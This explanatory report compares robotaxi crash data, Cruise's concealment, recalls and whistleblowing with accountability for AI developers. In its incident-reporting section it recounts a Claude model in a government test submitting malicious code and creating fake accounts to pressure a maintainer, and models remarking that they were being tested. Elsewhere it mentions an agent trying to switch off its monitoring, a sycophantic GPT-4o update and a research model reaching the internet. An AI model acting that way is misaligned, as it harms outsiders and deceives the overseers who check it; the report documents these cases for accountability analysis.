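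Waymo's researchers describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering an earlier part of the same record. They counted crashes in Waymo's reports under the Standing General Order and divided the total by its driverless mileage. For human drivers, they used police records from the same areas, giving more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They included every crash that fitted the category, regardless of who caused it.

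Chance is unlikely to explain the result. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 180, random variation in Waymo's count would move the reduction only between about 79 and 85 percent. The choice of human benchmark matters more. The researchers raised the human figure using a federal estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If the 82 percent figure uses the same correction, removing it would lower the reduction to about 74 percent, which is still large.

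The average human driver may be too weak a comparison, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. The reduction was still about 90 percent when the researchers compared Waymo with people driving recent models. Swiss Re contributed its own claims data, but Waymo staff were co-authors, so the study was not an independent check.

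Outsiders disagree mainly about how much the results prove. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who examined an earlier release of Waymo's data, compared that data in the New York Times in 2025 to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment clearly works. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, has long warned that robotaxis have driven too few miles to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers.

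These views are compatible. The evidence on injuries is strong, even though Waymo produced most of it. It provides little information about deaths and none about other companies' cars.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet caused deaths at exactly that rate, its chance of driving M miles without one would be

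e^(−1.09 × M / 100,000,000).

This chance falls to 5 percent when M is about 275 million. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly this distance, 270 million miles, but they have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. No driver could have done much to avoid the crash from a standstill, but a count that ignores fault, as Waymo's injury comparison does, has to include it. The distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

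Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. Estimating it to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence requires data on about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² is about 96. At the average human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur.

The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. Waymo has changed its software many times over those 270 million miles, so its record combines results from many versions. That is probably good enough if each version is a modest improvement on the last. After a complete rewrite, the earlier miles would be much weaker evidence about the new software.

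### What would be the "mile" for AI?

A mile is a useful unit because one mile of city driving is roughly as risky as another. General-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent. Suppose a model answers 10 billion requests in a month and its developer reports 50 serious incidents. That is one incident per 200 million requests, but most of those requests were for recipes, spreadsheet formulas and the like, which were very unlikely to cause a serious incident. If enough additional requests of this kind came in to double the total, the incident rate would halve without the model becoming any safer.

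A narrower unit works better for ordinary failures. If companies use AI agents to manage their files, a developer could count the tasks in which an agent had permission to delete something and report how often it deleted the wrong thing. Customers could compare two agents this way if the tasks were similar. For software that screens loan applications, the unit could be the application.

This kind of counting works less well for deliberate misuse, because attackers copy whatever gets past a model's safeguards. The developer may also never learn of the harm. A robotaxi company knows when its car hits a cyclist, but an AI developer may not know that a fraudster used its model to write a convincing letter to a pensioner.

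Incident data cannot show soon enough that the risk of a catastrophe is low. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below one in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, but developers replace their models every few months. If a catastrophe happened in the second year, the data would come too late to be useful.

Industries that need to find failures before they cause disasters study near-misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes that did not end in a crash, with some protection from penalties. An AI developer could similarly report that an agent tried to switch off its monitoring and a second safeguard stopped it, or that an employee found a way to extract weapons advice before any outsider did. Such reports would show which safeguards had failed and how many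 were left, though they would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

### What AI incident reporting has produced

Official reporting of AI incidents has so far given the public almost no information. Developers have had to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026, but SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The office's first annual summary is not due until January 2027, and it will combine the incidents without naming developers. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers send their reports to the AI Office. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes a report on each crash and names the company, though parts of the description may be missing.

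Volunteers and journalists fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2020, contains more than 1,000 incidents, mostly from news stories. It is useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often, because journalists are more likely to cover a strange chatbot conversation than a thousand wrongly rejected job applications.

Developers also disclose some incidents voluntarily. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The disclosure gave other companies a warning, but Anthropic chose what to include, and a developer that had found something more embarrassing could have chosen not to disclose it.

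The most revealing incident of 2026 happened in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

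In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own assessment, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had replayed the scenario to find out why the model attacked. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This counts against the explanation that the model took the target to be part of the exercise.

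Replaying an AI incident many times provides a count of attempts for that scenario, which crash reports lack. Crash investigators can simulate a collision, but they cannot put the same car back on the same street a hundred times and count how often it hits the same cyclist. Replays are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because newer Claude models attacked less often in them but also more often produced statements that they were being tested.

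The public learned these details because a government body ran the test itself and both organisations chose to publish what they found. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody was injured and the model deceived a stranger, while the law's deception provision covers a model that deceives its own developer. A better rule would require a report whenever a model under test attacks or deceives someone outside the test, whether or not the attack succeeds.

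## Do developers report truthfully and keep their commitments?

Crash and incident reports are useful only if companies don't lie in them, leave out facts that matter, or disclose those facts too late. A company that writes its own safety policy can also rewrite a commitment just before having to keep it, and this is usually legal.

In the best-documented case from the vehicle industry, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, told several regulators about a crash in October 2023 but omitted that its car had dragged the victim along the street.

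### Cruise's crash and the meetings the next day

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The woman suffered serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

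The fullest account is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate Cruise's response. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, and executives spent much of the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met any officials, and it appears as "the biggest issue" in notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA.

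Cruise planned to play the full video and answer any questions. It did not plan to point out the dragging.

| Officials | What they saw on 3 October | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. | Nothing |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed. The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's staff say they played or tried to play all of it. | Nothing explicit |
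| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Cruise did not raise it, but discussed it after the officials saw it |
| California Public Utilities Commission, by telephone | No video. Cruise says it offered one, but the commission's analyst swore that it did not. | Nothing |

A second analyst at the commission, Dilgassa (2023), swore that Cruise had not volunteered the video to her either. Her statement adds little evidence, because she dealt with the company only through a written request for data.

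During the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's presenter said that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel thought he might have been talking about how the fire crew freed the woman, but the presenter still did not mention that this car had moved.

### Two reports that left out the dragging

Cruise also had to report the crash in writing under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal drafted the first report, and he said he did not know about the dragging. Company policy required approval from a deputy general counsel who did know, but nobody discussed adding it to the draft. Cruise filed the report without mentioning the dragging at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA a video that showed it.

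In its second report, a week later, Cruise repeated the account and stated that there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for news and misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition. Cruise finally included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to. Some employees had believed that the form covered only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash".

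NHTSA discovered the dragging by watching the video. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. The omission therefore came to light because Cruise had given some agencies the complete evidence and officials talked to one another. An agency with only Cruise's written account would have had no reason to ask about the dragging.

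On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It gave two reasons: the car's behaviour showed that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars.

### Poor conduct or an intention to mislead?

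Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators at Cruise, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that the company intended to mislead them. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to city officials on the same day, which a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have been unlikely to do.

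Some of the firm's evidence suggests otherwise. Two senior employees were apparently relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. In the events the report covers, Cruise came closest to lying when it kept giving journalists inaccurate background information and an incomplete video into the afternoon of 3 October, hours after its leaders had learned what happened.

Quinn Emanuel conducted its inquiry without interviewing the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report left out General Motors' internal discussions. California regulators later rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

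Federal prosecutors went further than the law firm. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise would pay a $500,000 fine and submit to three years of conditions, and prosecutors could pursue the charge if it broke them (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

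Cruise's admission of a deliberate omission deserves more weight than the law firm's conclusion, because it was against the company's interest and prosecutors had seen some of the company's privileged documents. But companies sometimes admit to a charge to avoid a trial. No court tested the evidence about what any particular employee intended, and the public still does not know who, if anyone, decided on the omission.

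### Which penalty mattered?

In a simple economic model, concealment pays when

G > p × F,

where G is what the company gains by concealing something, p is the chance that someone discovers it, and F is the penalty if they do.

Cruise paid three fines totaling $2,112,500. California's Public Utilities Commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Kachwala and Shepardson 2024). NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million (Chapman 2024), and the criminal fine was $500,000. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, but to settle her claim rather than as a penalty for the omission.

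The three fines were tiny for a company of Cruise's size, together equalling roughly ten hours of its spending in 2023. Reuters' *GM to cut spending by $1 billion on robotaxi unit Cruise* (2024) reports that Cruise used up $1.9 billion in cash that year, which is about $5.2 million a day.

Suppose Cruise expected that telling the DMV everything would halt its service for a week and waste only a tenth of that week's spending. Concealment would then save Cruise about $3.6 million. This exceeds the $2.1 million in fines, so Cruise would still gain financially even if it were certain to be caught.

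Including the loss of the permit changes the result. Cruise's restructuring cost $500 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone, which brings F to about $502 million. Concealment worth $3.6 million would then pay only if the chance of discovery were below 0.7 percent. Some of these costs might have followed an honest report too, since the DMV suspended Cruise partly because of how its car behaved. But even if concealment caused only a tenth of the restructuring cost, the chance of discovery would have to be below about 7 percent for it to pay.

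Cruise's losses went beyond the cost of restructuring. It dismissed nine executives, cut a quarter of its staff and paused plans to expand to 20 cities. General Motors had once planned for the company to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*. In December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The suspension may have contributed, but GM (2024) attributed the decision to the time and money the business needed and to growing competition.

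The power to suspend a permit can also encourage concealment, because a company that fears losing its permit over a crash has more reason to hide the details. A regulator can reduce this problem by treating a company that promptly reports a bad crash much more leniently than one that hides it. If both faced the same suspension, a company would lose little by trying to hide the crash.

The model also depends on somebody weighing the costs, which the paralegal who misunderstood a message did not do. Large penalties can prevent such mistakes only indirectly, by giving managers a reason to have someone check the reports. The settlements addressed such mistakes more directly. NHTSA required a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings for at least two years, and the prosecutors required a compliance programme with annual reports.

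Personal liability gives managers another reason to be careful, because a company cannot treat a prison sentence as a business expense. In September 2026 NHTSA demanded information about how Tesla had certified its new robotaxi, the Cybercab. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) requires a Tesla officer to swear that the answers are complete and correct, and states that falsifying or withholding information can lead to up to 15 years in prison.

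### Tesla's late crash reports

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). When it opened the case, NHTSA recorded that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, although the rules then generally required them within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla submitted many of these late reports in a single batch and others one by one (NHTSA, 2025).

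According to Claims Journal, Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. This is plausible, since a company that repairs a data fault may well find a backlog of crashes. But it is a good defence only for crashes that Tesla did not already know about from another source, such as a complaint or a lawsuit.

NHTSA therefore asked for the date Tesla first learned of each crash. In its October letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed more than 100 reports and also requested a history of system failures since August 2021. It asked whether faulty communication equipment in the cars had contributed, and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had read about in a newspaper.

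Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty since. For now, the audit is evidence of serious delays but not of deliberate concealment.

Late reports do harm even when the delay is accidental. If two of the four crash reports that prompted NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cameras had arrived months late, the pattern would have been much harder to see, and the cars would have stayed on the road with the same software in the meantime.

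NHTSA can fine a company at most about $139 million for a related series of late reports. That is far more than Cruise paid, but only about 0.14 percent of Tesla's 2024 revenue of roughly $98 billion.

### How frontier developers have kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on the commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on securing model weights, for which 11 scored zero.

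These scores measure what companies have shown in public. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the study cannot show how many companies broke their promises, only how often the public cannot tell.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The evaluation group METR later found that 12 of the 20 companies that had made the promise had such frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the 12 frameworks against risk management practices from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The researchers graded the companies' promises rather than their conduct, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score badly.

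Several developers have been late with their safety documents or have not published them:

- Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.
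- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. It released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published one in August. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release.

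Google relied on the label "experimental" and OpenAI on "not a frontier model". The labels may have been accurate, but people were already using the models, and each company had decided for itself whether it owed them a report.

These releases all came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The following month The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group read the framework as requiring models at that level to have protections against acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions.

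OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It conceded the wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require these protections only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it thought this model could not do. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The alleged breach is unproven, but the dispute shows how much a developer can gain from loosely worded commitments.

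SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to discourage a deliberate breach. If delaying a model by a day would cost a developer more than that, the fine alone would not make it wait, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent. In either place, a developer could also lose customers or government contracts over a breach.

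### Changing the promise first

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it before it takes effect. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would apply to the model, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change as a weakening of the standard. Anthropic had listed the change in its policy's public record of revisions, so it did not misreport or conceal it. But anyone who had relied on the earlier commitment lost its protection shortly before it would have applied.

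Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping on its own would not make the world safer if competitors carried on, and it promised regular public reports on risk instead. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

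The argument about competitors has some force, because a careful developer that stops may lose its influence over how the technology develops. But competition is also the pressure that safety commitments most need to withstand, and a commitment that lapses under that pressure gives little evidence of what a developer will do when keeping its word would hurt its business.

### What whistleblowers add

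Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy, but they cannot see whether a developer carried out the tests it describes or gave its safety staff the resources it promised. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future AI systems. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share. Outsiders could not have discovered this from OpenAI's products.

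Insiders' accounts still need checking. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in 2024 that chief executive Sam Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI responded that a law firm's review had found that the board's decision to dismiss him in 2023 was not based on concerns about product safety or security. This finding does not establish whether the information was accurate, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review, whereas the public could read most of the law firm's reasoning in the Cruise case.

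In the inequality, whistleblowers raise p, the chance of discovery. Suppose 100 employees know about an omission, as at Cruise, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because colleagues share managers and fears, and many will assume someone else has already told the regulator. Nothing in the public record suggests that a Cruise employee alerted the DMV.

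Employment contracts can make staff less likely to speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed this, chief executive Sam Altman apologised and the company released former staff from the terms. California's SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop the employees it covers from reporting catastrophic dangers.

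It does not cover contractors, and at Cruise a contractor was among the first to see the evidence. Hours before the engineer's message, he photographed a trail of blood at the scene and had some understanding that the car had dragged the woman. A contractor who tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities could be in a similar position.

Since 2015, American vehicle law has also offered rewards to whistleblowers. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall faulty engines. An award from NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty against Cruise would have been worth between $150,000 and $450,000 to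 an employee who qualified.

SB 53 offers no such award. Even if California copied the federal percentages, a single violation could bring an employee at most $300,000, which may be too little to make up for a lost career at a frontier developer. Anonymous reporting and protection from dismissal are therefore likely to matter more. Neither helps much if the developer's framework is too vague for an employee to tell whether the company has broken it.

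## Can a faulty system be withdrawn after release?

A company's mistaken claim does less damage if somebody can quickly withdraw or repair the product. Companies can update driving software remotely across a whole fleet. The recalls at Cruise, Zoox, Waymo and Tesla show that sending the update is usually quick, but that recognising a defect and finding a remedy that works can take much longer.

### How a software recall works

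A recall begins when a manufacturer decides, through its own monitoring or under pressure from NHTSA, that its product has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has five working days to file a public report on the defect, the vehicles affected, the history of the problem and the remedy. For example, Zoox decided on 6 March 2025 to recall software that braked too hard, and filed its report on 13 March, the last permitted day.

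A company can file a recall report before it has a permanent remedy. When Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, it had only restricted their use in bad weather and updated their maps. NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy later in an amended report.

Manufacturers normally have to notify owners, but robotaxi companies own their cars and can install an update themselves. In June 2026, Waymo took 13 days to update 3,871 cars that had been entering freeway construction zones. Privately owned cars take longer. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90 percent of the two million cars in its Autopilot recall had received the remedy by the first quarterly count, in early 2024, and almost 99 percent by the end of 2025. That is much better than Ford's brake recall, in which one in five owners had not had the repair after about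 seven months.

These figures show how many cars received a remedy, and even an ineffective update could reach 99 percent of recalled cars. NHTSA does not approve remedies in advance. If it doubts a remedy, it can open an inquiry called a recall query, request crash data and test updated cars. After a hearing, it can order the manufacturer to do more.

### From the first harm to the remedy

The times below run from the first known harmful or dangerous event to the remedy.

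| Recall | First known event | Remedy | Time | Who judged the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, moving after a collision (950 cars) | 2 October 2023 | On test cars by 2 November 2023 | At most 31 days | Cruise; NHTSA closed its case after Cruise had ceased operations |
| Zoox, hard braking (258 cars) | 24 April 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 197 days | NHTSA, partly from Zoox's data |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 44 days | Waymo; NHTSA began an inquiry a year later |
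| Waymo, construction zones (3,871 cars) | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 days | Waymo |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (4,488 cars) | October 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 | Up to two months so far | Nobody yet |
| Tesla, Autopilot misuse (2,031,220 cars) | January 2018 | From December 2023 | Almost six years | Tesla, then NHTSA, which had doubts |

Cruise was the quickest to have a remedy, but its driverless cars stayed on the road for more than three weeks after one of them dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company spent about three weeks studying driving data and running simulations to find out whether the fault could recur. It paused the driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits.

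Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about three to 27 such collisions over the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo has now driven. Cruise said that with the update its car would have stayed still after hitting the woman. The driverless fleet never returned to service, so nobody learned how well the update worked in driverless service. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, its summary, *Automated Driving System* (2025), cited the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

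Zoox and the regulator disagreed about whether its cars had a defect. Two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test cars that had braked unnecessarily hard, and both suffered minor injuries. The company introduced temporary precautions the day after each crash. It updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November, but continued to argue that the problem was too mild and too rare to be a safety defect. It agreed to a recall four months after finishing the updates.

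NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) explains why the agency was satisfied with Zoox's software update. NHTSA analyzed hard braking and linked Zoox's software to four collisions, including one that Zoox had not been required to report under the Standing General Order. Data from Zoox then showed that the problem had stopped after the update. This is a fairly good way to judge a remedy, though NHTSA relied on the company's data. The recall put the fault on the public record but made no repairs.

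Zoox acted faster the next year. After a crash on 8 April 2025, it had new software by 17 April and filed a recall on 1 May.

### Waymo's repeated repairs

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a company can update its software quickly and still not fix the problem. In September 2025 one of its cars slowed for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo released new software on 5 November and agreed to a recall in December. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

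Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven more cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, in some cases because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began resuming it on 25 June with software meant to recognise construction zones better.

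Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three cars entered a closed freeway lane three days later, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and still had no permanent fix on 30 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A second recall filed on 19 November concerned police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update almost two weeks before filing.

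Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn freeway incidents, and the unfixed fault has posed little danger since the company stopped driverless freeway rides. Restricting what a system may do can protect people long before anyone knows how to repair it, provided the company doesn't lift the restriction too soon. In June Waymo itself decided when the cars were ready to return, but this time California's DMV will have to agree before they go back on the state's freeways.

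### Tesla's Autopilot remedy

Tesla's recall took much longer because the defect lay partly in how people used the product. Autopilot is a driver assistance system, and its warnings did not keep some drivers attentive. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after identifying 11 crashes at emergency scenes, the earliest in January 2018. It later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla filed the recall in December 2023, after discussions with the agency.

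The delay may have been longer than six years. The first widely reported American death with Autopilot in use happened in Florida in May 2016, and NHTSA closed an earlier investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

Tesla's update was meant to strengthen the controls and warnings, but by April 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes that raised concerns about it and had opened a recall query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed, since there might have been more without it. NHTSA's own test with the camera obscured is stronger evidence, at least for that condition. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency could find no difference between when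 driver warnings began before the update and when they began after it. NHTSA could run this test because it had access to the cars.

### Changing a model on the developer's computers

Most people use the leading AI models through the developer's servers. The developer can therefore replace a model for all of them at once without having to track down individual owners, much as Waymo can update its fleet.

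OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update, released on 25 April, flattered users excessively and encouraged some of their doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was slightly wrong, but that it had released the update because its other tests and trials with users looked good.

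In July 2025 xAI turned off text replies from its chatbot Grok on the social network X after Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The company blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours.

The company was slower in January 2026, when people were using Grok to create sexualised images of real women and children. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, and announced only days later that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. In the meantime, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Being able to switch off a feature immediately helps little if the company hesitates to do it, and no change to Grok could remove the copies of images that people had already shared.

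Withdrawing a popular model can also upset the people who rely on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because many users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. If a hospital or a power company depended on a model, switching it off might be dangerous. Developers and customers therefore need to have a fallback ready before an emergency, such as an older version or a way to do the work without AI.

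### OpenAI's pause and halt system

A developer may also need to stop a model before release. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can now stop the model output of any job within 35 seconds of a halt order.

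OpenAI's 35 seconds is far shorter than the 24 days Cruise took to pause its fleet, but Cruise's period began with the crash, while OpenAI's begins when somebody gives the order. If staff take six hours to notice that a model is misbehaving, another 35 seconds hardly matters. Even a prompt order may come too late to prevent some kinds of harm. In 35 seconds, a 10-gigabit connection can carry about 44 gigabytes, which is too little for the weights of a very large model but more than enough for a list of passwords. Keeping the model off the internet is therefore at least as important as being able to stop it.

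OpenAI also decides when to use the system. A regulator that had to rely on the system would want to watch an unannounced drill and learn who has the authority to order a halt that would delay an important product.

### Weights that anyone can download

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta could ask websites to remove them but could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

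Google faced a milder version of this problem in late 2025, when US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that its Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but it had already published the weights, so anyone with a copy could keep using it. Releasing a corrected version does not help either if the people causing harm prefer the old one.

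Some advantages of open weights come from the same permanence. A company that builds on a downloaded model keeps it even if the developer changes its plans, and researchers can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. For a model with modest abilities, these benefits may easily outweigh the risk of a fault that can't be corrected.

A developer needs much better evidence before publishing the weights of a more dangerous model than before offering it as a service. One sensible approach is to run the model on its own servers for several months first. It could then find and repair many faults while it still controlled every copy, though it might not discover what users could do by retraining the model. A developer that promises to withdraw a model if necessary also has to be able to protect the weights, because theft could put copies beyond its control.

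### Harm that an update cannot repair

A recall prevents future harm. If a fault in a fleet injures one person a month, fixing it after two months instead of eight prevents six injuries. Now suppose an AI model helps someone release a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Switching off the model an hour later would stop it from helping anyone else, but most of the harm could come from the pathogen already released.

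Even with perfect control over a model, a developer cannot take back information the model has already disclosed. If it has revealed a company's trade secret or explained how to make a weapon, the people who received that information will still have it after the developer changes the model.

How far an authority should trust a developer's word depends partly on whether a failure can be remedied after release. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the developer can correct the model and somebody can compensate the customer, so letting the developer judge its own product first is fairly safe. Relying on the developer's judgement is much riskier when one failure could kill thousands of people.

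### Who can order a model off the market

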